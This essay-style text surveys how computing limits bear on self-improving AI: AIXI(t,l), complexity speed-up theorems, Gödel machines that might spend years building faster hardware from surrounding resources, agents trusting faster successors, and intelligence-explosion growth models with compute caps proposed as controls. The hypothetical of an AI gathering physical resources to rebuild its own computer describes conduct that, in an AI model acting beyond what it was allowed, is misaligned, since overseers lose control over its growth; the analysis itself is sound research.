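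The agent would also run short of memory, because it continues each program's computation from one cycle to the next and has to store the unfinished work of up to 2<sup>l</sup> programs. Each extra bit of l can double the memory it needs. The preparation takes time proportional to l<sub>P</sub>²·2<sup>l<sub>P</sub></sup>, usually far more than the cycles themselves take, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Hutter calls the factor 2<sup>l</sup> "unreasonably large" and thinks a direct implementation is possible at best for toy problems.

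These limits make the agent's computing time finite and predictable, but an agent can be computable without them. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) defines an agent, UCAI, that limits neither the running time nor the length of the programs it considers. It uses a programming language in which every program halts. It computes expected rewards digit by digit and stops once it can tell which action is best. If two actions had exactly equal expected rewards, it would compute forever, so Katayama adds random low-order digits to the programs' weights, which makes a tie almost impossible.

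A faster chip would let UCAI make the same choices sooner. With AIXI(t,l), the owner can use the chip to raise t or l, and the agent may then choose better actions.

### Constant speed-ups and growing budgets

In 1965 two mathematicians proved that no fixed increase in speed changes which problems a machine can solve within a given rate of growth. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, sorted infinite sequences of zeros and ones by how fast a Turing machine can print them. A sequence belongs to the class S<sub>T</sub> if some machine, with as many tapes as it needs, prints the first n digits within T(n) steps. Their speed-up theorem states that

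S<sub>T</sub> = S<sub>kT</sub>

for every positive constant k that a program can compute. If T(n) is n², allowing 1,000·n² steps adds no sequence to the class.

Hartmanis and Stearns prove this for a factor of two by starting from any machine and building one that stores two of the old tape squares in each new square. The new machine can then do in one step what the old one did in two. Repeating the construction gives larger factors. The new machine needs more symbols and a larger table of rules, so it amounts to better hardware, rather like a processor that handles 64 bits at a time instead of 32. S<sub>T</sub> already allows all these machines, so a faster chip adds nothing to it.

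More time makes more problems solvable if the extra time grows fast enough with the size of the problem. Let f(n) and g(n) be two time limits for a problem of size n. According to the time hierarchy theorem, if f(n)·log f(n) becomes negligible compared with g(n) as n grows, some problems are solvable within a constant times g(n) steps but not within any constant times f(n). Hartmanis and Stearns proved an earlier version, with f(n)² in place of f(n)·log f(n). The space hierarchy theorem is the corresponding result for memory, and it requires only that f(n) itself become negligible compared with g(n). For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n² steps, and some can be solved with n² bits of memory but not with n bits.

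Both proofs use a machine with the larger limit to simulate the machines with the smaller one. For each of those machines, there is an input on which it finishes the simulation and gives the opposite answer, so it solves a problem that none of them solves. The theorems require that a machine can compute the larger limit without exceeding it, which is true of ordinary formulas such as n³ and 2<sup>n</sup>. Some contrived limits that fail this condition can be raised enormously without making any more problems solvable.

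No single chip can turn a budget of n² steps into one of n³ for problems of every size. Fitting n³ steps into the time that n² steps used to take requires a chip a thousand times faster at n = 1,000 and a million times faster at n = 1,000,000. One upgrade only raises the largest n a system can handle, as in the table above. A system that designs its own chips could therefore add problems to its class in this sense only if it never stopped designing faster ones.

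Changing a machine's design can sometimes save more time than making it faster. Hartmanis and Stearns show that a machine with one tape can do in about T² steps whatever a machine with several tapes does in T steps. The gap is that large for some problems, such as checking whether a text of length n reads the same in both directions. This takes about n steps on two tapes but about n² on one, because the head has to keep moving between the two ends. For long enough texts, adding a second tape therefore saves more time than any fixed increase in speed.

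### What "capable" leaves out

Hutter's discussion of encrypted messages shows how much a missing time limit can matter. A common encryption method publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. AIXI would find them easily, because the published number determines the primes and AIXI's definition sets no limit on computing time. AIXI(t,l) could also find them in theory, but Hutter concedes that no practical amount of preparation time would be enough.

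Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction also gives no limit on time or memory. It concerns a program R that is "not capable" of solving a problem X. Suppose the limit is T steps, and R spends E steps editing itself, after which the new version solves X in S steps. The proof counts the editing as part of R's own solution, so there is a contradiction only if E + S is at most T. If the limit applies only to the time spent on X after the editing, S can be below T while E + S is above it. The new version can then solve X within the limit without contradicting the assumption that R could not.

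This can happen without any new hardware. Suppose a program can make at most 1,000 comparisons each time it looks for a name in an unsorted list of a million. It will usually fail. If it sorts the list once, using about 20 million comparisons, it can then find any name in about 20.

Unlike time, memory can be reused. Suppose R edits itself using at most m bits, and the new version then solves X in the same m bits. The whole process uses at most m bits, so R could already solve X within that limit. The proof is therefore valid for a machine with fixed memory, but it fails if R obtains another m bits, because the new version may need all 2m.

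Yampolskiy concludes informally that an agent able to produce a more intelligent one "would already be as capable as that new agent". With unlimited time and memory, or with only memory fixed, the two agents can eventually solve the same problems. One may still be faster, and in the same paper Yampolskiy counts solving problems faster or with less memory as an improvement.

In the same paper, Yampolskiy argues that a system would need all its memory to model itself, so it would have no room left for the result. Any external memory it writes to becomes part of the system and has to be modelled too. An upgraded system could simulate its old self and store the result, but it could not do both for its enlarged self. The argument assumes that the memory's contents can't be compressed, though, and a mostly empty memory can be compressed a great deal. It also applies only to a complete simulation,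 and a program can often improve a small part of itself without simulating the rest.

### Search through a fixed set of programs

Recursive self-improvement can be very efficient if the system has a reliable measure of which programs are good at finding better ones. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) studies a finite set of programs, each with fixed probabilities of generating the others. The current program generates a candidate, which takes over if it has a lower score. The score is the expected number of steps needed to reach the best program in the set.

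In Wang's example with four programs, p<sub>1</sub> is the best. Program p<sub>2</sub> generates p<sub>1</sub> three times out of four, so it needs 4/3 steps on average to reach p<sub>1</sub>. Program p<sub>3</sub> generates each of the four with equal probability. It would need four steps on average if it ran until it generated p<sub>1</sub>, but generating p<sub>2</sub> switches the process to p<sub>2</sub>, which lowers the average to 8/3.

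Wang simulated sets of up to 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) programs, starting from a program that generated all of them with equal probability. The expected number of steps rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the set's size, so doubling the number of programs added only a few steps. In 100 runs on one of the largest sets, every run reached the best program.

But the search has to know the scores in advance. Wang notes that computing them takes longer than going through every program to find the best one, so the simulations do not show that the search reduces total computing time. A usable system would need to judge a program with little computation and without examining all the others, and Wang leaves that problem open.

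A faster chip would run the same search in less time without changing the number of steps. With a thousand times the speed and a thousand times the memory, the owner could compute scores for about a billion programs in somewhat more time than a million took before. If the trend continued, the search itself would need about 50% more steps. The best program in the larger set might be much better than the best in the smaller set, for example because it was too long for the old machine. Wang's result guarantees nothing about programs outside the chosen set.

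### Growth that needs endless memory

Ando (2025), in *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data*, gives conditions under which a system that feeds on its own output grows without bound. The system has a context, which for a language model is the text it keeps and reads before writing more. Write ‖C(t)‖ for the size of the context after t rounds, and Ω(m<sub>t</sub>) for the amount of information in the system's latest output. The theorem assumes that the output contains more than some threshold Γ of information whenever the context is larger than Γ, and that the context grows according to

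‖C(t+1)‖ ≥ ‖C(t)‖ + δ·Ω(m<sub>t</sub>)

for some fixed positive δ. Once the context exceeds the threshold, every round adds at least δΓ, so its size goes to infinity.

The growth rule assumes unlimited memory, because it requires the context to keep growing whatever its size. Ando acknowledges this and considers a context with a maximum size W. The context grows until it reaches W, the system drops the oldest text, and the context grows again. Ando therefore interprets the theorem as describing the limit as W goes to infinity.

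To test the theorem, Ando ran Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on a laptop for ten rounds. With random sampling, the context grew by about 22 tokens, or pieces of words, per round and reached 218. Without random sampling, it settled at 9 tokens. At the faster rate, the context would reach a limit of 8,000 tokens after about 370 rounds, so a ten-round test cannot show what happens near the limit. Doubling the memory would allow only about 370 more rounds.

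The theorem also does not show that the system improves. One of Ando's proposed measures of information is the number of bits a standard compression method saves, and a million repetitions of the same letter would score very highly on it. Ando claims that this method shortens every non-empty string by at least one bit, and uses the claim to argue that a threshold of 1 is always available. No lossless method can shorten every non-empty string, because there are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits and only 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 shorter ones.

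Processor speed also matters. In Ando's formula, the computing needed per round grows with the square of the context's size, so a chip a thousand times faster could process a context about 32 times as long in the same time per round. If the context grows by the same amount each round, the total work grows with the cube of the number of rounds, and the faster chip could complete only about ten times as many rounds in the same total time.

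## Formal agents that can rebuild their own computers

The owner of an AIXI(t,l) agent sets its limits on time and memory. By contrast, a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful, might build itself a faster computer. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) sees no reason why it should not, but he defines the machine with a processor that never changes. His main theorem may therefore stop applying once the machine has rebuilt its hardware.

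### The Gödel machine and its optimality theorem

The machine's life consists of T numbered cycles. The string s(t) holds everything in its memory at cycle t, including its program p, its inputs and outputs, and a clock. Env(t) is the state of the world outside. A fixed function F, which represents the processor, produces each state from the one before:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)).

The program can rewrite itself but not F. Its usual goal is to maximise the utility u(s, Env), the expected total reward from the current cycle to cycle T.

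The starting program has two parts. One acts in the world, by any method the designer likes, and the other searches for proofs. The searcher has axioms about the rewards, the environment, the starting program and the hardware. In one of Schmidhuber's example hardware axioms, a 64-bit counter that holds the address of the next instruction rises by one each cycle unless it is full or a certain bit signals a jump.

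The searcher runs many small proof-writing programs, and the designer fixes each program's share of the time in advance. If a program with a share of one thousandth needs a million steps to write a proof, the whole search takes at most a few billion steps. The searcher is software, so the machine can replace it with a better one.

The searcher tries to prove a target theorem about a candidate rewrite. A single bit, the switchbit, determines whether the rewrite takes over at a time t<sub>1</sub> slightly in the future:

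u[s(t<sub>1</sub>) with switchbit 1, Env(t<sub>1</sub>)] > u[s(t<sub>1</sub>) with switchbit 0, Env(t<sub>1</sub>)].

Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 states that, if the axioms are consistent, running a rewrite found in this way has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The proof relies on the right-hand side of the target theorem being the expected reward of keeping the current program, which would go on searching and might find better rewrites later. If waiting an hour would lead to a much better rewrite, and switching now would lose this chance, the right-hand side would be larger, so the target theorem would be false and the searcher could not prove it.

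The last step requires the axioms to be true, because the theorem guarantees actual reward only in that case. Consistent axioms can still describe the wrong processor, and may then prove a target theorem that is false of the real machine. Even with true axioms, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any useful rewrite before its lifetime ends.

### Ten years of building in a life of a hundred

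Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine with a known lifetime of 100 years. It might prove that it will earn more reward if it spends 10 of those years building faster hardware from the physical resources around it.

Suppose reward is proportional to total compute and the machine does no other computing while it builds. It gets 100 years of computing at its old speed if it keeps the old hardware, and the equivalent of 90k years if it builds hardware k times as fast. Building therefore earns more reward if k is more than 100/90, or about 1.11. If building took only half of the old computer's capacity, the machine would get the equivalent of 5 + 90k years, and k would need to exceed about 1.06.

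The machine could also keep building for longer. If the speed of the hardware grows at a continuous rate g for as long as building continues, then b years of building followed by T − b years of computing give a total of

(T − b)·e<sup>gb</sup>.

The derivative with respect to b is e<sup>gb</sup>[g(T − b) − 1], which is zero at b = T − 1/g. The machine should therefore start computing when 1/g years remain. If 1/g is T or more, it shouldn't build at all.

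| Growth in speed per year | Best building time out of 100 years | Total compute, in years of the old machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 100 |
| 2% | 50 years | 136 |
| 5% | 80 years | 1,092 |
| 10% | 90 years | 81,031 |

A group of astronomers worked out a closely related problem in December 1999. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered someone with a fixed budget and a calculation that would take N months on a current computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, their version of Moore's law. A person who waits s months before buying a computer finishes after

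s + N·2<sup>−s/18</sup>

months. This is smallest at s = t<sub>c</sub>·ln(N/t<sub>c</sub>), where t<sub>c</sub> = 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Anyone whose calculation would take less than 26 months should start immediately. For a calculation of 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year and then compute for 26 months, which saves a little over three months.

The best plan leaves exactly t<sub>c</sub> months for computing, however large the calculation. This matches the result for the Gödel machine, because t<sub>c</sub> equals 1/g when speed doubles every 18 months. The astronomers fixed the amount of computing and minimised the time, while the machine in the example fixes the time and maximises the computing. Some Gödel machines would face the astronomers' version of the problem, such as one Schmidhuber describes that earns a reward of 1/t for settling Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved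 problem about prime numbers, in time t.

Schmidhuber's machine has to improve its own computer, while an astronomer can wait for other people to improve theirs. *Computational Asteroseismology* replies to Gottbrath and colleagues that buyers should also consider the cost of replacing outdated parts and the time spent fixing a computer with many processors. If moving to the new hardware took the Gödel machine one more year, the break-even speed would rise to 1.12. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the waiting calculation and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

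Schmidhuber notes that the machine only has to prove which of two expected utilities is higher, so it doesn't need to know exactly how fast its new hardware will be. Proving that a factory will probably at least double the machine's speed would be enough to justify spending ten years building it, although the proof would need many axioms about the physical world.

### When the new computer replaces the old one

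Suppose the machine builds a new computer but leaves its old processor running. The decision to build is a software change, after which p orders parts and directs robots. The new computer is part of the environment, so the old machine sends it problems and reads its answers as inputs. F stays the same. Theorem 4.1 covers this case without modification, provided the axioms correctly describe the factory and the new computer.

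If the new computer sends back a proof that some rewrite is useful, the searcher on the old processor must rebuild that proof step by step from its own axioms, which is usually far quicker than finding it. The searcher can record as a theorem that its memory holds certain bits, but this doesn't establish that the message in those bits is true. For answers it can't check, such as a weather forecast, it needs an axiom about how reliable the new computer is.

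If the new chip replaces the old one, F becomes a different function, but the hardware axioms still describe the old chip for every cycle up to T. If the new chip carries out four instructions per cycle, the axiom that the counter rises by one is false, and so are many conclusions about when programs will finish. The machine may also prove contradictory theorems, for example if the old axioms imply that a bit is 0 at a certain cycle and the machine reads a 1. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including the target theorem for a harmful rewrite. Theorem 4.1 assumes consistent axioms, so it no longer applies.

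A faster clock can distort the reward as well. In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, total reward rises by 3 for each cycle in which two particular input bits are both 1. If the signal lasts a second, a chip that runs ten times as many cycles per second collects ten times the reward, even if the machine achieves nothing more. The designer could avoid this by defining reward per second.

Designers could also describe the replacement chip in advance. Since F depends on Env, it can follow one set of rules while the old chip is in use and another after the change. To cover chips that nobody has designed yet, the axioms would have to state how any circuit behaves, given its diagram. Theorem 4.1 would then hold through the chip change, and the description of how circuits work would be the fixed part of the theory. The machine could not easily correct its axioms afterwards, because in Schmidhuber's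 example of revising them, the additions all follow from the old ones.

Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine should use probabilities, because real hardware makes errors. One unexpected bit doesn't contradict an axiom that gives the expected result a probability of 99.9%. But if the axiom describes the wrong chip, its predictions will keep failing.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) claims that a Gödel machine, as defined, can neither predict nor control changes to the device that runs it. This claim is compatible with Schmidhuber's example if the new hardware stays separate. It seems too strong as a claim about every possible Gödel machine, because F can depend on the environment. But it fits the hardware axioms that Schmidhuber writes out, which all describe a single unchanging processor.

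### Putting a value on an upgrade

Many formal agents do not represent their own hardware at all. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that the standard framework leaves out an agent's physical implementation. In that framework, an agent and its environment exchange actions and observations. Write h for the history so far and ha for that history followed by action a. The agent calculates

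v(h) = u(h) + γ·max<sub>a</sub> v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ<sub>o</sub> ρ(o | ha)·v(hao)

and takes the action with the highest v(ha). Here u(h) is the utility of a history, γ is a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing o after action a.

An agent that can solve these equations exactly in the time available would make the same choices on a faster chip. Hibbard proves a similar result about software. An agent will never change its policy if it chooses its next policy along with its next action, has enough computing power to find the best pair after every history, and changes policy only for a strict improvement. Any better policy would have to do better after some later history, but the agent already makes the best choice there. The proof also assumes that the environment can affect the agent only through observations, which rules out someone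 replacing its chip.

Real agents can only approximate the equations, so they would benefit from more compute. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) explains why the equations can't measure this benefit. To find out what it would decide with a thousand times the compute, the agent would have to run the larger calculation on its present chip, while the environment kept changing. The equations also use the same ρ and the same sets of actions and observations at every future step, so they can't represent a more accurate model or a new camera.

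His remedy is an agent that learns from experience how its actions, including upgrades, affect its later utility. In simplified form, the agent looks back from time t and calculates how well things went from each earlier step i onwards:

pv<sub>t</sub>(i) = [Σ<sub>j=i…t</sub> γ<sup>j−i</sup>·u(h<sub>j</sub>)] / (1 − γ<sup>t−i+1</sup>).

The denominator corrects for the fact that recent steps have had less time to accumulate utility. The agent then makes a record h′<sub>t</sub> of each past action and the value that followed it, and looks for the program that best explains the record:

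q = argmax<sub>q</sub> P(h′<sub>t</sub> | q)·ρ(q).

P(h′<sub>t</sub> | q) is the probability that q would produce this record, and ρ(q) is higher for shorter programs. This program is the agent's self-model. The agent uses it to estimate the probability of each value r after a possible action a, and chooses the action with the highest expected value:

v(h<sub>t</sub>a) = Σ<sub>r</sub> r·P(r | h′<sub>t</sub>a, q).

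Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and adding memory raises the agent's utility from a steady 0.5 per step to a steady 0.6, which raises the value from 5 to 6. After a few such upgrades, q may predict that more memory will raise the value again, without the agent having to work out what it would do with the memory. Hibbard's full version also discards any value that an action raised by changing what people want.

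Hibbard gives chess as an example. Ferreira found in 2013 that a chess program's rating depends roughly on how many moves ahead it searches, so a programmer can estimate how well a faster version will play before building it. The method needs past upgrades to learn from, and Hibbard proposes that designers make some upgrades to the agent during a training stage. Even then, the agent would learn little about the value of a quantum computer from a few additions of memory.

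The value of an upgrade can also depend on the resources other agents have. In earlier experiments by Hibbard, two programs repeatedly played matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each program predicted its opponent with a lookup table that grew when the program won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the table space and the other never recovered. In such a contest, a self-model that learned only from actions and values could be badly wrong if the opponent upgraded too. Hibbard also describes a version of the self-model that learns from observations as well, which would help if they let the agent anticipate the opponent's upgrade.

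### An agent run by its environment

Orseau and Ring make the agent part of its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the usual assumption as a clean separation between agent and environment. Orseau and Ring argue that an agent that relies on this separation may take serious risks because it doesn't recognise that something outside it could alter its computer or memory.

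They remove the separation in stages. They start with an agent that can rewrite itself but gets a fixed number of steps per interaction and a fixed amount of memory. Next they let the environment change the agent's code and memory, while an imaginary computer of unlimited power still runs the code. Finally, they let the environment run the code too. Write π<sub>t</sub> for everything that makes up the agent at time t, and π<sub>1:t</sub> for its history up to then. The value of a history is

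V(π<sub>1:t</sub>) = Σ<sub>π<sub>t+1</sub></sub> ρ(π<sub>t+1</sub> | π<sub>1:t</sub>)·[γ<sub>t+1</sub>·u(π<sub>1:t+1</sub>) + V(π<sub>1:t+1</sub>)].

The probability ρ now describes how the environment turns one state of the agent into the next. The best agent is the starting program π<sub>1</sub> with the highest value among all programs of at most l bits.

The length limit l applies only to the starting program. The definition needs no time limit because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. If the agent's actions lead to a faster chip, ρ includes the effect of the agent running on it, so a hardware change needs no special treatment.

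Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern called its "heart" survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the agent must find ways to avoid them. It could turn neighbouring cells into extra memory or circuits, but it could not make the grid update faster. In this framework, the laws of the environment set the fixed limit on computing resources.

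The definition does not provide a way to find the best agent. Hibbard objects that it gives no method for calculating ρ, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we "greatly lack insight" into ρ, because it stands for the universe we live in. They also show that no single agent can do well in every environment, because for any agent one can describe an environment that checks for its code and always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

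### Trusting a faster successor

An old computer can simulate a much faster one only very slowly, so an agent that wants to hand over control to a successor on a faster computer has to judge it without knowing exactly what it will do. *Vingean reflection* uses the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win. Similarly, an agent could try to prove that all of its successor's actions will be safe without having to list them.

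An agent has difficulty approving a successor that uses the same logic. Suppose an agent acts only when a formal system A proves that the action is safe, and its successor follows the same rule on a faster chip. To approve the successor, the agent needs a proof in A that, for every action b, if A proves b safe, then b is safe. But Löb's theorem states that if A proves "if A proves X, then X", then A also proves X. If the agent had such a proof, A would therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

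In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. They find that a simple approach can prevent such an agent from justifying even an obviously safe rewrite, a problem they call the Löbian obstacle. An agent could instead give its successor a weaker formal system that its own system can prove sound. With ten systems, each able to prove the next one sound, the agent could approve a line of at most nine successors.

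Theorem 4.1 is compatible with the Löbian obstacle because it concerns only rewrites that the machine has already proved useful. The obstacle may reduce the number of such rewrites. Schmidhuber says that any proof of a target theorem also shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. But the machine has to find that proof first, which may require it to trust proofs that its successor has not yet written.

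A change in speed alone may be easier to justify. If the successor runs the same program on a faster chip, the agent may be able to prove that the successor will make the same decisions sooner. The agent then doesn't have to prove that those decisions are good, because it would have made them anyway. But if the successor uses the extra speed to search further before each deadline, it may act on proofs the old machine would never have found, so the agent again has to trust the successor's reasoning.

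Too much trust causes a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point, but the exact time doesn't matter. If it can prove that its successor will press the button, it can leave the task to the successor. The successor and every later version can reason the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

Waiting for faster hardware can have the same result for a different reason. If hardware improves forever and the machine has no final cycle, another year of building always yields more total compute eventually, so there is no best date to stop building. Schmidhuber's machine avoids this problem because it has a known lifetime of only 100 years, and the astronomers avoid it because their calculation has a fixed size.

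In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each change a system makes to itself should come with a proof. People could then prove that the system has certain properties even though it changes while it runs. For a new chip, such a proof could cover the circuit diagram, but only physical tests could show whether the factory had built the chip correctly.

### How much of itself a machine can model

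*Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, makes the same point as Yampolskiy about complete self-models: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." But a Gödel machine needs only a description of its hardware and its starting program. Schmidhuber says that storing this description inside the program is no fundamental problem, because a program can contain the means to print its own text. It can do this by using one piece of text as both instructions and data, so it doesn't need an endless series of copies.

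A small machine can also store a short description of a much larger chip if most of the chip's parts are identical. It could use this description to prove useful facts about the chip, such as how long an instruction takes, even though it has too little memory to simulate the whole chip.

The machine also can't read all of its own memory accurately while it runs, because some parts, such as the instruction counter, change while being read. In Schmidhuber's design, the machine checks whether the part it is about to read would change during the read. If so, it can sometimes work out the value by analysing its own code.

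Yampolskiy adds that an agent can't predict what it will think without thinking it first. A faster computer can partly avoid this limit when predicting an older machine. If it is a thousand times faster and has enough memory, it could simulate a day of the older machine's work in under 90 seconds, provided it knew what inputs that machine would receive. But it could not always give the older machine a correct prediction in advance, because that machine might be programmed to do the opposite of any prediction it receives. The faster computer would have the same difficulty predicting itself.

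An agent can decide whether to upgrade without a complete prediction. It can keep the new computer separate at first and give it problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. Hibbard suggests similar tests on sample inputs, with the agent using new hardware only once the hardware is reliable enough. Good results on such tests would be weaker evidence about tasks the old machine can't check, such as planning for the next fifty years.

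## Growth models with fixed and with growing computing power

An AI system that plans for the next fifty years may replace its computer many times in that period. Growth models describe a long series of such improvements with a few equations. Researchers assume an equation for how fast capability rises, estimate its constants, and calculate the result, but nobody has proved that AI progress follows any of these equations. Many of the models hold compute constant, usually because the researchers chose to study how far software could improve before new chips arrive.

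### Growth that reaches infinity on a definite date

In the simplest growth model, dI/dt = aI, capability I has a fixed doubling time. Jafari and colleagues study a more general case,

dI/dt = a·I<sup>p</sup>,

where p measures how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and all the doubling times together add up to a finite total. Capability reaches infinity after a time

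T = I(0)<sup>1−p</sup> / (a(p − 1)).

Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, capability may grow forever but is finite at any given time.

The formula comes from writing the equation as I<sup>−p</sup> dI = a dt and integrating both sides. Growing from I(0) to I takes time [I(0)<sup>1−p</sup> − I<sup>1−p</sup>] / (a(p − 1)). When p is above 1, the term I<sup>1−p</sup> shrinks to zero as I grows, so the time approaches T. A real system would not reach infinity, so a blow-up date means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

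Suppose software of quality A improves at the rate

dA/dt = a(AC)<sup>0.8</sup>,

where C is compute. If C stays at 1, the exponent is 0.8 and there is no blow-up. Starting from A = 1, software follows A = (1 + 0.2at)<sup>5</sup>, and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. Now suppose better software leads to better chips, so that C = A<sup>0.5</sup>. Then AC is A<sup>1.5</sup>, the exponent becomes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and A reaches infinity at t = 5/a. With fixed compute, A has only reached 32 by that date.

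If C = A<sup>k</sup>, where C is compute and A is software, the exponent is 0.8(1 + k). It is above 1 only if k is above 0.25, meaning that each doubling of software raises compute by more than about 19%.

If compute instead grows for outside reasons, with chip makers doubling C every year regardless of A, then A eventually becomes roughly proportional to C<sup>4</sup> and grows 16-fold a year. This growth is exponential, so A remains finite at all times.

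A cap on compute also prevents blow-up. Suppose C rises as A<sup>0.5</sup> until it is 1,000 times its starting level and then stops. Software follows the blow-up path until A reaches a million, at about t = 4.7/a, and then the exponent drops back to 0.8. At t = 5/a, when A would become infinite without the cap, it is 32 million. Jafari and colleagues propose power caps and throttling as deliberate controls on growth, but a cap set this high would take effect only after most of the acceleration had happened.

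They also suggest estimating p from records of past progress, as the percentage change in dI/dt that goes with a 1% change in I. The estimate depends on the scale, although they claim that it doesn't depend on the benchmark weights or the scaling of individual scores. Their scale sets capability to zero at a chosen reference date. Suppose dI/dt = I<sup>2</sup>, so p is 2. If a different reference date makes every reading one point higher, the measured p is 4 where the original reading was 1, although this shift doesn't change whether or when the model blows up.

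### A simulation with no new chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, studies the fixed-compute case in detail. An intelligence explosion is a period of rapid AI progress that results from AI doing the research. Its simulation begins when an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. The company's compute stays constant from then on.

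The model has three equations:

dS/dt = a·R<sup>λ</sup>·S<sup>1−β</sup>

R = (bL)<sup>α</sup>·(cC)<sup>1−α</sup>

L = dS.

S is the level of software, L is research labour, C is compute for experiments, and R combines L and C. The letters a, b and c are constants, as is d in the third equation. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. A positive β means improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

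With computing power C constant, dS/dt is proportional to S<sup>1+λα−β</sup>, where S is the software level, so progress accelerates if λα is larger than β. Davidson and Houlden write this condition as r > 1, where r = λα/β. Their median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2 and an exponent of 1.05. They assume that software doubled every three months before automation and doubles about eight times faster after it. With these numbers and no ceiling, S would become infinite in about 11 months.

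The model therefore includes a ceiling on software improvement. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. In the median case, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up from automating research | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
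| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden drew values at random from these ranges and ran the model many times. At least three years of progress happened within one year in about 60% of runs, and at least ten years of progress did in about 20%. They attribute half of recent progress to growing compute, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. The distance to the ceiling is especially uncertain because they estimated it by comparing AI training with human learning and guessing how much human learning could improve.

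This model's equations and its estimate of r both depend on the fixed-resource assumption. Davidson and Houlden started from a measured value of 1.4 for image-recognition software and raised it to about 4 to include gains in capability and improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines for which to invent new algorithms. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits by 2030. The two hardware adjustments cut r by more than half, so anyone who adds growing compute to the model but keeps r at 1.2 will underestimate progress.

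In the median case, doubling compute (C) makes software improve about 23% faster. With λα at 0.3 and r at 0.6, software progress slows down if compute is fixed, but it accelerates if new chips raise compute faster than S<sup>2/3</sup>.

Davidson and Houlden rightly describe constant compute as a conservative assumption. They also ran a variant in which compute grows about 4,000-fold over five years while AI gradually takes over the research. The share of runs with ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, but this variant also used a higher r and a more distant ceiling, which they think probably explain the difference.

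### Chip design and chip factories as feedback loops

The simulation covers one of three feedback loops that Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip-technology loop, it also designs better chips. In the third loop, which covers the full industry, AI and robots build more chip factories and the equipment inside them.

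Several weak feedback loops can together produce blow-up even if none does alone. In the earlier equation, dA/dt = a(AC)<sup>0.8</sup>, let C be the quality of the chips times their number, and suppose that quality and number each rise as A<sup>0.2</sup>. The software loop alone gives A an exponent of 0.8. Adding either better chips or more chips raises the exponent to 0.96, and adding both raises it to 1.12. Therefore, even if a proof shows that the software loop fades out on fixed hardware, growth across the whole industry could still blow up.

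The loops also take very different amounts of time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, gives examples ranging from seconds to decades. An AI might redesign the code around a model in seconds, while better methods for training a model take months. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the patterns on the most advanced chips, could take decades. A growth model with fixed compute may therefore describe the first months of an intelligence explosion well but later years badly.

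### Can research labour replace compute?

Even with fixed compute, the outcome depends on how much extra researchers can achieve on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this with a number σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is above 1, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research. They combine research compute K and labour L into research effort

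F = [γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>,

where γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, this becomes K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>, the form that Davidson and Houlden assume.

The table shows how much research effort increases when γ is one half.

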